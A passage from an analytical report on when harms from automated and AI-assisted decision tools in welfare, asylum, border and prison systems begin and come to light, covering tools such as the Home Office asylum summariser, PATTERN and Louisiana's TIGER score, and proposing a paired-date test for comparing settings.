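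Expansion removed checks that had depended on skilled staff. HMRC's payroll check is the best-documented example. In Australia, staff had been able to get payslips from employers, but the automated scheme shifted that work to recipients. MiDAS removed the official who would have decided whether a discrepancy was fraud. A pilot tests the whole procedure, including the people who carry it out, so its results stop applying once the agency changes the staff, the data or the order of the steps. For dating purposes, each such change should count as a new start of use, with its own first harm. On that basis, the Child Benefit checks have three records (2024, 2025 and 2026), and the five-year window applies only to the 2025 record.

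Targets made these faults harder to see from inside the departments. HMRC's managers tracked the losses they had prevented and the proportion of claims that broke the rules, but had no target or direct measure for what happened to eligible claimants. DWP has promised gross savings of £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31. It also aims to cut overpayments across the welfare system to 2.8% of spending by 2028–29, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). If an honest claimant's payments stopped for a month, neither target would show it. DWP already samples benefit payments every year to measure mistakes that hurt claimants, and estimates that its own errors and those of other public bodies left people £1.2 billion short in 2025–26. It could sample the claims its models flag in the same way.

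HMRC cited few complaints and little compensation as signs that the harm had been limited. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. But it had stopped payments to more than 14,000 eligible claimants, and it compensated only those who could show financial loss or distress.

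## Dating failures at borders and in asylum decisions

HMRC learned of its mistake because parents noticed a missing payment and called. Asylum applicants have no similar sign that something has gone wrong. They may wait months for a decision, nobody tells them whether software helped to produce it, and a wrong refusal can look much like a right one. Investigators can sometimes find out when an agency started using a tool on applicants, but they can rarely find out when the tool first did harm.

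### A tool that summarises asylum interviews

Home Office staff interview people who claim asylum in the UK about what they fled, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool sends the transcript to a large language model, which writes a short summary for the official who will grant or refuse the claim. The tool does not flag or score anyone. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group after a six-month investigation, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

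A summary can state something false or leave something out. Suppose a woman says that police detained her twice and that she fled after the second time, but the summary mentions only one detention. If the official deciding her claim relies on the summary, her later mention of a second detention may seem invented, and many asylum claims depend on whether the official believes the applicant. The summaries in the pilot had no references to the relevant parts of the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

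The Home Office ran that pilot in two decision-making units, for eight weeks from May 2024 and another eight from September. Specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Decision-makers who received the remaining summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript than a comparison group. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion in each group met the quality standard, so the department concluded that the tool had not changed the quality of decisions.

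This conclusion covers only summaries that specialists had already screened, so it offers little guidance on what happens when decision-makers also receive the worst 9%. The pilot was also small, with 334 logged cases that used the tool and 95 that didn't. About 6% of asylum decisions get the lowest quality score, which usually means the outcome was probably wrong. Even if reviewers had checked every logged case, chance could have shifted the difference between the groups by about five percentage points, so the tool could have nearly doubled the rate of the worst decisions without the pilot reliably showing it.

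Some of the other pilot figures come from a small number of people. Critics often cite the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which matches six of the 26 survey respondents. The Home Office acknowledged that it had not chosen representative units and recommended continuous monitoring during any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards.

The start date of wider use is slightly uncertain. In a written answer titled *Asylum* on 13 April 2026, Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, said that the summarisation tool was due that month (Norris, 2026). Two weeks later, in another answer with the same title, he said it was "not yet fully operational" (Norris, 2026). Open Rights Group dates the rollout to all asylum caseworkers to April.

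### The 45 failures among 203 summaries

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 of the summaries produced since the rollout. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the department's disclosures, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The full Open Rights Group report gives the same percentage, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The other 19 summaries have no published result. If they all failed, the failure rate would be 32%.

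If the 203 summaries were a random sample, a confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved the result. The simplest formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion that failed and *n* is the number checked. With *p* = 0.222 and *n* = 203, the range is 16.5% to 27.9%. The Wilson method, which is usually more accurate for proportions, gives 17.0% to 28.4%. Probably between about 17% and 28% of all the summaries would have failed the same check.

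Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review. Of these 56, 30 failed again, which is 15% of the original 203, with an interval of about 11% to 20%. This figure probably does not include every bad summary, because second-stage reviewers could overturn a failure but never saw summaries that the first reviewer had wrongly passed without comment.

The Home Office has not said how it chose the 203 summaries, so outsiders can't tell whether the interval applies. Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", a term for spot checks that may or may not be random. The true failure rate could be well below 22% if specialists picked summaries that looked suspicious, or well above it if they mostly checked summaries of short interviews in English. Caseworkers' complaints can't explain much of the result, since Illingworth says the inbox for bad summaries received only seven reports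 in four months.

Open Rights Group stresses that specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this percentage relies on an estimate based on the number of cases it handles, about 17,500 a month or roughly 70,000 over four months. The real number of summaries may be much lower, because not every caseworker uses a tool as soon as it is available.

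The small percentage sampled also matters less than it may seem, because a random sample of 203 estimates the overall failure rate almost equally well whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But the sample is too small to compare groups. If 20 of the 203 interviews were with Eritreans and four of those summaries failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among Eritreans would run from about 8% to 42%. The sample could therefore easily miss a serious problem with one language or nationality.

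### What "failed" means

Illingworth reports that the Home Office explained its marking in September 2026. A summary fails if the specialist judges it not useful for getting to know the case, or scores it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. The specialist also scores relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot by itself make a summary fail.

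This makes the 22% hard to compare with the pilot's 9%. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. After the rollout, a summary could omit an important fact and still pass, unless the specialist decided the omission made it useless. But a summary could also fail for being unhelpful, which was not one of the pilot's stated reasons for removal. Open Rights Group is right that the later rate is higher, but the two numbers do not show that the tool got worse.

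The change in screening is clearer. In the pilot, specialists stopped bad summaries from reaching decision-makers. They cannot be doing that now, because they made only 203 checks in four months. As with HMRC's payroll check, the pilot's results stopped being a good guide once the screening changed.

Nobody has published the number of people whom the Home Office refused, or kept waiting, because of a bad summary. A failed summary is also not an incident if the decision-maker notices the mistake in the transcript, so 22% of 70,000, or about 15,000, would not be the number of harmed applicants even if the sample were random and the estimate of 70,000 correct.

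### The caseworker as a safeguard

The Home Office tells its critics that trained caseworkers make every decision and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), it told WIRED that staff cannot use the tools in isolation and that it regularly monitors their performance. If every official reads the whole transcript carefully, most errors in a summary should do little damage.

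Illingworth doubts that they do. The 23 minutes saved in the pilot came from time spent on transcripts, so he argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is a little too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without skipping anything, and pilot users described the summaries as refreshers. But the comparison group must have spent about 72 minutes on each transcript, and some of the reduction to 49 could have come from skimming. The pilot relied on staff's reports of their own work, so it cannot settle the question.

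Conditions in asylum offices make skimming more likely, because inexperienced officials with high targets have good reason to trust a fluent summary. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined these conditions before the summarisation tool's full rollout. He found that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's own figure for the same period was 62%, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. In a survey, 84% of decision-makers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output. Staff typically left the job after about 11 months.

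The applicant is best placed to spot a mistake but cannot see the summary. Illingworth notes that applicants can correct the record of their interview, but Norris told Parliament that the department does not release details of its processes or tools to them. According to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, lawyers commissioned by the campaign group concluded that failing to tell applicants about the AI was "likely to be unlawful". This is a legal opinion, not a court ruling.

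The inspector could investigate but has not said whether he will. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED story, his office asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The office told WIRED that it could not confirm topics in advance. It also pointed to its earlier finding that the "effectiveness and reliability were varied" for the Home Office's policy search tool, but that finding does not cover the summaries.

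### Searching country policy

The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat interface that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Officials use those notes to judge whether someone would be at risk if returned. The department tested the tool with 50 decision-makers between October and December 2024 and estimated that it saved 37 minutes per case. By July 2025 it had reached all decision-making units.

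A false statement in an interview summary affects one claim, but a misleading answer from the tool about, say, police protection in a particular country could affect every claimant from that country whose decision-maker asks a similar question. Staff who use the tool are required to open the full policy note, and they should catch some of these errors if they do.

The department has reduced its checks on this tool as well. In April 2026 Norris said that subject experts were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Open Rights Group found no quality control for the text the tool generates.

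Tuckett's survey from July and August 2025 gives a rough picture of use. Of 252 decision-makers, 95 had used the policy search tool and six had used the summarisation tool, perhaps in the pilot. Another 38 said they had used other AI tools. Among the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the information was accurate and relevant and 15% disagreed. Inspectors also found that staff had inappropriately used applications such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, which managers said they had dealt with. Official launch dates would therefore miss the earliest use of language models in asylum cases.

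In July 2026 it emerged that a language model may have contributed to an asylum refusal. The Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official note that said they could safely return. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) reports that a senior judge found the note had probably never existed. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported that the judge described the document as hallucinated by AI. No published evidence links the note to either of the approved tools, and an official could have used an unapproved chatbot, so recording this case as the first harm from Asylum Policy Search would be a guess.

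### Estimating age from a face

A child who arrives alone in the UK should get a social worker, a school place and suitable accommodation. Many have no reliable proof of age, so border officials first judge whether they look under 18. Angela Eagle, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that the department hoped to introduce facial age estimation during 2026 to test those judgements. In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) lists age estimation among the tools that the immigration system is trialling or using, but does not establish whether it is on trial or already in use.

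Developers train these systems on photographs of people whose ages they know. The software learns which facial patterns go with which ages and uses them to estimate the age of a new face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024, and the best average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces. They also varied with age, region of birth and photograph quality, so a single average is a poor guide to the likely error for a tired teenager photographed at a port.

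Age estimates with a seemingly small average error can still misclassify many people close to 18. The table assumes an average error of two years, with estimates normally distributed around the person's true age. These figures are illustrative and do not come from tests of any Home Office system.

| True age | Chance of an estimate of 18 or over | Chance of an estimate of 21 or over |
|---|---|---|
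| 15 | 12% | 1% |
| 16 | 21% | 2% |
| 17 | 34% | 6% |
| 19 | 66% | 21% |

If officials treated everyone with an estimated age of 18 or over as an adult, they would misclassify about a third of 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 21 would protect most children but leave 79% of 19-year-olds below the threshold. Those cases would need a fuller assessment, because placing adults among children is also risky.

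A child whom officials wrongly treat as an adult may have to share a room with adult strangers and go without school or a social worker. Some children have ended up in immigration detention or adult prisons. Officials were making these mistakes before they had any software to help them. The Helen Bamber Foundation and other charities used council data to identify more than 1,300 children whom the Home Office had wrongly treated as adults in the 18 months to June 2023. An imperfect tool could therefore still be an improvement, and its error rate should be compared with the officials' own.

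Treating the software as an independent second opinion would be risky, though, because it and the official rely on the same face. A 16-year-old who looks 20 may mislead both, and the official may feel more confident because the software gives the same result. Interviews with a social worker over several meetings add different evidence.

### Two American tools

Hurricane Score counted a person's existing supervision towards their risk of absconding. In a simplified example, two people with the same history could therefore receive different scores.

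Suppose the formula gives each of them 22 points for their history and adds 5 points for each level of supervision. Anyone with 30 points or more moves up a level. The first person starts at level 1, scores 27 and stays there. A cautious officer starts the second person at level 2, so that person scores 32 and moves to level 3. At the next review the second person's score is 37, although neither person has done anything new.

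The developers may have included the level of supervision because officers presumably watch people more closely when they see signs of risk, so it could help predict who will abscond. But an officer who treats the score as new evidence is counting the earlier judgement twice. To measure the effect, an auditor could recalculate everyone's score at the same level of supervision and count how many people would cross a threshold. There are no published figures on how many people had stricter supervision because of this input. The agency no longer uses the tool, but it is unclear when it stopped.

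Asylum Text Analytics, at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, uses machine learning to look for similar wording in different asylum applicants' written accounts. Closely matching wording can indicate fraud, but it can also have innocent causes. People who fled the same attack may describe the same events, and a busy translator or legal charity may use standard phrases for many clients.

In 2015 the US Board of Immigration Appeals held that an immigration judge could use similarities between applications against an applicant only after giving notice of them and a reasonable chance to explain. Applicants whom Asylum Text Analytics flags get no such notice, so they may face closer scrutiny over similarities they could easily have explained.

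The agency breached procedure by expanding the tool nationally without an approved privacy assessment. This doesn't prove that the tool wrongly flagged anyone, but it may leave outsiders not knowing when to start looking for harm. A privacy assessment describes what data a system uses and why, and it is often one of the first dated documents that outsiders can read.

### Voice matching in English tests

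A much older British case is easier to date. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed organised cheating at centres offering an English test that many foreign students took for their visas. Some candidates had a stand-in take the spoken test. The Home Office asked the American company that ran the test, Educational Testing Service (ETS), to identify the cheats.

ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice in tests taken under different names. Two trained listeners then checked each match, and ETS classed the test as invalid if both confirmed it. It classed other tests as questionable, mainly because they came from centres with many invalid results. The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that of about 58,000 tests taken between 2011 and 2014, ETS had classed roughly 34,000 as invalid and more than 22,000 as questionable, together about 97% of the total.

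The Home Office treated an invalid result as proof of deception and began cancelling visas in 2014. Students lost their courses and fees, and the government detained or removed some of them. Many had to leave the country before they could appeal, until the Court of Appeal ruled in 2017 that appealing from abroad was not an adequate remedy.

The matching itself may have been fairly accurate. Peter French, a forensic speech expert who gave evidence for the government, estimated that well under 1% of matches were false positives. There was also a great deal of real cheating, so the base rate was high, unlike in most fraud screening. But even 1% of the invalid results would be about 340 tests.

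French's estimate also could not cover every mistake. The software might correctly recognise a repeated voice in a recording that ETS had filed under the wrong name. An innocent student who obtained that recording would hear someone else speaking, just as a guilty student would, so the student's best evidence against a false accusation could appear to confirm it.

In March 2016 the Upper Tribunal criticised the evidence for its many shortcomings and found that two students had not cheated. In 2022 it took a much more favourable view and held that the evidence was strong enough that anyone accused had to answer it. According to the National Audit Office, about 12,500 people had appealed by 2019 and 3,600 had won. Some won on human rights grounds, which does not establish that they were innocent, and the auditors could not say how many innocent people had been accused.

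### Dates that remain unknown

The table lists the start of use separately from evidence of failure. "Unknown" means no published document or testimony establishes the date, and it should not be treated as zero in later calculations.

| Case | Mechanism | Start of use | First harm | First internal warning | Public disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Case Summarisation, UK | Generated text | May 2024 (pilot), April 2026 (rollout) | Unknown | 2024 | April 2025 (pilot errors), October 2026 (later errors) | None known |
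| Asylum Policy Search, UK | Generated text | October 2024 (pilot), July 2025 (rollout) | Unknown | March 2026 at the latest | June 2026 at the latest | None known |
| Facial age estimation, UK | Machine learning | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | No specific failure known | Not applicable |
| Hurricane Score, US | Statistical score | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2026 at the latest | Tool retired, date unclear |
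| Asylum Text Analytics, US | Machine learning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2026 at the latest (missing privacy approval) | Unknown |
| English tests, UK | Voice matching and human listeners | 2014 | 2014 | Unclear | March 2016 at the latest | Individual appeals only |

A detection lag can be estimated only for the English tests, where it is up to about two years. This estimate treats the tribunal's ruling as the first time outsiders could have learned of the problem, although students had been protesting their innocence since 2014.

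Unusually, the public could read about the summarisation tool's 9% error rate a year before the Home Office gave the tool to all caseworkers. Earlier disclosure would not have helped much, because the department already knew about the errors and went ahead. Outsiders obtained the post-rollout failure rate only through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests.

OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, the department will have to change models. It will then need new checks, because those done on the old model's summaries won't show how often the new model's summaries fail.

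To date the first harm, someone would have to connect a faulty output to a refusal that a tribunal later overturned. The necessary records may exist, at least for policy searches, since Norris told Parliament that the Home Office logs every question staff ask. But Tuckett found that a change of computer system had left the department unable to send appeal results back to the units that made the decisions. The department expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Until those results reach the people who check the tools, it could lose an appeal because of an AI error without recording that AI was the cause.

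## Dating failures in prisons and parole

A successful asylum appeal suggests that an official made a mistake. Prisoners rarely get that kind of evidence, because a prisoner denied parole because of a risk score cannot show what he would have done if released. Investigators can date such failures mainly where a prison service has to check its own scores and publish the results.

### How a risk score works

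Developers start with records of people who left prison years ago and find out which of them the police later rearrested. A statistical method then identifies the facts, such as age and past convictions, that best distinguish the rearrested people from the rest. The developers convert these facts into points and use cut-offs to divide the totals into levels such as low, medium and high.

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons has used a score called PATTERN since January 2020. Its developers applied boosted regression, a machine learning method, to the records of about 149,000 people released between 2009 and 2013, but the result is a fixed table of points. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) includes the table in use at the time.

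A hypothetical 45-year-old man has a middling criminal record (16 points), a high school diploma (−4), two completed prison courses (−4), an untreated drug problem (0), and no history of violence or prison misconduct. His age adds 14 points, for a total of 22, which is low risk (9 to 30). An otherwise identical 28-year-old gets 28 points for age, for a total of 36, which is medium risk. He could lower his total to 30, which is low risk, by completing residential drug treatment.

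A prisoner's risk level affects how soon they get out. Federal prisoners with eligible offences can earn ten days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay at low or minimum risk.

### Louisiana's bar on parole

Louisiana uses a statistical score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). Researchers at Louisiana State University and the state's corrections department developed it with a federal grant, mainly to identify which prisoners most needed counselling, treatment or job training. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), they used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 releases, and the department has used the score since 2018.

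Officials had good reasons to want TIGER. One told the university that staff had previously relied on experience "and the biases that came along with that". The older 13-question tool was 62% accurate and rated most prisoners medium risk, so it gave the parole board little help. The university puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more. That figure doesn't show how many people rated moderate or high risk would not have reoffended, and that number matters most if the rating can keep them in prison.

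Since August 1, 2024, Louisiana has made a low-risk rating a condition for parole. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists it with other conditions, such as three years without a major disciplinary offence. Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) shows that one route to parole already required a low-risk rating. The 2024 act applied the requirement to most people already in prison, and another law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after August 1, 2024.

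A 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News found that the score is based mostly on things a prisoner cannot change, including past crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations. It leaves out what people do in prison to rehabilitate themselves. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating. Some of them were ineligible for parole for other reasons, so the score alone barred a smaller, unknown number. The parole board confirmed that by mid-December 2024 it had cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score.

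One of those hearings was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, and had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before the hearing, he found out by letter that his moderate rating made him ineligible. He had once violated his parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score.

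In 2021 the board had paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, after a member asked at his hearing whether the score might be wrong. When ProPublica interviewed him, Allen had followed his parole terms for nearly four years. One success is weak evidence of the error rate, since many people in any moderate-risk group will never reoffend. The state could estimate that rate by checking what happened to everyone rated moderate or high risk whom the board released between 2018 and July 2024.

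According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), about 23% of the people the board released returned to custody over five years. The board's chair cites this as evidence that its approach works. However, people followed for five years must have left prison before the 2024 rule took away the board's power to overrule the score. The low figure may therefore support restoring that power.

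The score's effect on the total number of releases is harder to isolate. WRKF (2026), a Louisiana public radio station, reports that the board held 714 hearings in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 1,785 in the previous two, but the stricter disciplinary rule also contributed to the drop. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a Crime and Justice Institute forecast that the state's prison population will double by 2034, but that forecast reflects the whole rollback of parole, not only the score.

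### What compulsory reviews found in PATTERN

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Justice Department to review PATTERN every year and publish the results, so PATTERN would get full marks for outside inspection on the accountability score. In August 2020 the department hired two outside researchers. They and the prison service's own analysts found errors at several stages.

| Error | People affected in November 2020 | Correction |
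|---|---|---|
| Wrong points and a wrong cut-off in the published scoring rules | 1,745 in the wrong level | Rescoring due by February 28, 2021 |
| Mistakes in the data used to set the points | 14,170 (11%) would change level | New version adopted in April 2022 |
| Staff mistakes in scoring by hand | More than 20% had a different level from the computed one | Automatic scoring from August 2021 |

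The developers had made mundane data mistakes, such as counting each day of work in a prison factory as a separate completed work programme. When the reviewers corrected the data and ran the model again, 37 of its 60 weights changed. About 5,500 people would have crossed the line between low and medium risk. The old version had rated 2,893 of them too high and 2,585 too low.

Hand-scoring errors affected the most people, more than 26,000 in a population of about 130,700. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports that staff had recorded only the final risk level, so analysts had to obtain the paper forms to find out what had gone wrong. Full automation removed this source of error, which supports the authorities' argument that software can treat prisoners more consistently than staff do.

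The department promised in its original January 2021 report to reassess all 14,170 people, but a revised version cut this to 1,745 because the attorney general had not approved the new model. People affected only by the data mistakes had to wait until 2022.

The department said the mistakes had not affected anyone's ability to earn time credits, because the pandemic had disrupted prison programmes. But in 2020 officials also used the scores to help decide who could move to home confinement, and the review does not say whether mistakes kept anyone in prison. The first harm may therefore date from spring 2020, but this is unproven.

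Later reviews also measured differences between racial groups. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examined people released in the year ending in September 2019. The table gives its results for men on the general scale, which predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years.

| Group | Rearrested or returned | Rated medium or high, among those not rearrested or returned | Difference from white men with the same score |
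|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 19% | – |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 6.6 points less likely |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 4.3 points less likely |
| Native American | 72% | 41% | 12.5 points more likely |
| Asian | 28% | 12% | 9.3 points less likely |

The false positives included roughly 3,000 Black men and 1,200 white men. Some of this gap would appear even if a given score meant the same risk for everyone, because more of the Black men had characteristics that predict rearrest. To account for this, the last column compares men with equal scores. It shows that PATTERN overstated the risk for Black men relative to white men. The separate violence scale instead understated Black men's risk by nearly five points.

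Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, PATTERN overstates their risk by more than the table shows. The prison service announced in 2023 that it was working on a measure based on reconviction.

The men in these figures had left prison before PATTERN came into use, and the researchers scored them afterwards to see how it would have classified them, so the figures do not count prisoners whom it harmed. Checking the tool is also slow. A three-year prediction takes at least three years to test, and this review appeared almost five years after the last man's release. The gap between Black and white men grew from nothing detectable among those released in 2014 and 2015 to 3% in 2017 and more than 6% in 2019. The attorney general changed the cut-offs in 2022, which reduced the racial impact but did not eliminate it.

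### Michigan's classification pilot

Michigan was due to begin testing a new way of assigning prisoners to security levels on December 1, 2026. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the pilot covers selected men's prisons. A prisoner's level affects how freely he can move, how closely staff watch him, and whether he can take job training or college courses. The new system, developed with the non-profit Recidiviz, draws on continuously updated data instead of information collected at scheduled reviews. The state's announcement does not call it AI, and the role of machine learning is unclear.

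The department wants to reduce violence, and cites national figures showing that assaults on prison staff rose 77% between 2019 and 2024, and assaults between prisoners rose 54%. Prisoners are often the victims, so better classification could protect them too. The figures do not show that poor classification caused the increases.

Officials expect the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but the announcement does not include the calculation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prisoners will assault someone next year. The old system puts 200 prisoners in high security, including 20 of those 50. If the new system also puts 200 in high security but includes 26 of the 50, the department could call that a 30% improvement. Even so, 174 of the 200 prisoners in high security would not have assaulted anyone.

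Before a pilot like this starts, a monitor should record:

- the inputs, the software version, and who can override a result
- each prisoner's existing level and the level the new system would give him
- assaults per 1,000 prisoners, by one fixed definition, at the pilot prisons and at similar prisons outside the pilot
- staffing, lockdowns and course places at both groups of prisons
- how the department calculated the 30%, and what result would make it stop

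The old security levels matter because the system changes the behaviour it predicts. If staff move a man to high security and he then assaults nobody, the restrictions may have prevented violence or he may never have been dangerous. Comparing him with similar men whom the old system left at a lower level would help show which.

### Listening to prisoners' calls

US prisons commonly record prisoners' calls, apart from those to lawyers. Software can now transcribe the recordings and alert staff when certain words appear. Voice identification software turns a recording of someone speaking into a numerical profile and compares it with others. If two profiles are similar enough, it treats the two voices as the same person's.

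In July 2026 the Texas company LEO Technologies announced Verus Voice AI, which identifies prisoners who make calls with someone else's personal identification number. There is a reasonable case for this, because prisoners sometimes force others to hand over their numbers. Stan (2026) found in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* that the company goes further on its product page than in its press release. In the release, it emphasises that qualified staff review every finding. On the product page, it invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for it, and offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified".

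Searching all conversations for a voice carries a much greater risk of error than checking each caller against the owner of the number. Suppose the software gets one comparison in every 1,000 wrong, whether or not the two voices belong to the same person. Checking callers would produce about one false alarm in every 1,000 calls made by the owner. Searching for one sample among 10,000 voices would produce about ten false matches and at most one correct one.

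US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is considering a similar system for detainees. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, reports that the system would build voice profiles from millions of archived calls. These would include the voices of people outside who answered, so a detainee's mother could be affected without ever having been in custody. In October 2026, ICE told potential suppliers that it had not yet set a limit on how long it would keep the profiles. It was only requesting information, so the system has no date of first use to record.

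Most of the errors critics expect from these tools are still predictions. Transcription software could render an innocent sentence as a threat, and a keyword alert could flag a joke, but neither LEO's marketing nor ICE's request shows how often this happens. One documented failure in call monitoring involved no AI. In 2015 The Intercept reported that leaked records from the prison telephone company Securus included at least 14,000 recorded calls between prisoners and lawyers. Securus said it had no evidence of recording such calls without the parties' knowledge and consent.

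### Why few prisoners complain

A federal prisoner with a grievance must normally try to settle it informally, then complain to the warden within 20 days, then appeal to a regional office and again to headquarters. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, prisoners cannot sue over prison conditions until they have completed every available step, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that missing a deadline can end the case. The act also generally bars damages for emotional harm without a physical injury. Lawsuits per prisoner fell by more than half in the decade after it passed. Challenges to the length of custody usually follow a separate procedure with its own restrictions. Federal appeals courts have held that the act does not cover people in civil immigration detention.

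Prisoners also depend on the staff they would complain about. If an officer retaliates with a false charge of serious misconduct and the prisoner is found guilty, the PATTERN table above adds 12 points for the next three months. The 45-year-old in the earlier example would go from 22 points (low risk) to 34 (medium risk). In Louisiana, a major disciplinary offence rules out parole for three years.

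Prisoners also have difficulty telling outsiders, because staff can listen to their calls to relatives and reporters. Louisiana's corrections department refused to let ProPublica interview Alexander in person or by phone. He cannot read or write, so another prisoner read him the reporters' letters and wrote down his answers.

Even without these obstacles, complaints would probably not have exposed PATTERN's data mistakes, because no prisoner could have known that the developers had miscounted other people's factory work.

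### The dates so far

| Case | Mechanism | Start of use | First harm | First internal warning | Public disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER as a bar to parole, Louisiana | Statistical score | August 2024 | August 2024 | 2021, if a board member's doubt counts | April 2025 at the latest | None known |
| PATTERN, scoring and data errors | Points set by machine learning | January 2020 | Unknown, possibly spring 2020 | Autumn 2020 | January 2021 (hand scoring: December 2021) | 2021 to April 2022 |
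| PATTERN, racial differences | Points set by machine learning | January 2020 | Unknown | 2021 at the latest | December 2021 | Partial, April 2022 |
| Michigan classification | Unclear | Due December 2026 | None known | Unknown | No specific failure known | Not applicable |
| Verus Voice AI | Voice matching | Unknown, on sale July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No specific failure known | Not applicable |

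The detection lag in Louisiana was at most about eight months, which is short for a setting with so little oversight. But legislators had passed the rule in public, and it worked as they intended. For the mistakes in PATTERN's data and published scoring rules, the lag was at most a year, and disclosure led to corrections because the department acknowledged the mistakes.

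## Testing whether harm appears there first

The failures dated so far come from welfare offices, asylum systems and prisons. They cannot show that harm reached those places first, because there are no dates from other settings to compare them with. A fair test needs to compare the same technology in a setting with weak oversight and in one with strong oversight, using the same five dates for both.

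### The paired-date test

An investigator who starts from a scandal already knows half the answer, so several of the steps come before anyone looks for harm.

1. Choose a technology and one kind of failure, such as voice software that confuses two people, and write the choice down. A procurement register is a better source of ideas than the news.
2. Find the earliest use in a setting that scores 4 or below on the accountability table, and in one that scores 8 or above. Fix the starting year in advance and search equally hard for both.
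3. Fill in the five dates. The true first harm lies somewhere between the start of use and the earliest harm that anyone has documented.
4. Estimate exposure in both settings.
5. Where no failure has come to light, write "unknown after 23 months of use", not "none".
6. Compare the dates. The low-accountability setting certainly came first only if its earliest documented harm predates any use in the other setting. The same rule applies in reverse, and other results are at best a leaning.

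A system that makes more decisions will usually harm someone sooner, even if its error rate is no higher. Suppose two agencies use software that wrongly flags one person in every 10,000. An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a month can expect its first error after about a month, while one that makes 1,000 can expect it after about ten months. Comparing the number of decisions before the first harm, or the rate of harm per decision, accounts for this difference.

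Step 5 matters because reports arrive late. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. Where both dates were available, the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. So four months after a harm begins, only about half of the failures that will eventually enter a database have a public record. True delays are probably longer, since these figures leave out harms that are still hidden.

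Abraham and colleagues correct for reporting delays with nowcasting, which estimates how long reports usually take to arrive and scales up recent counts accordingly. If half of all reports arrive within four months, and ten harms from four months ago have been reported so far, the true figure is probably about 20. Nowcasting cannot account for failures that are never reported.

### Four pairs

The pairs below show how the test works, but they are not a fair sample. They break the rule in step 1 because the low-accountability case in each pair was already well known.

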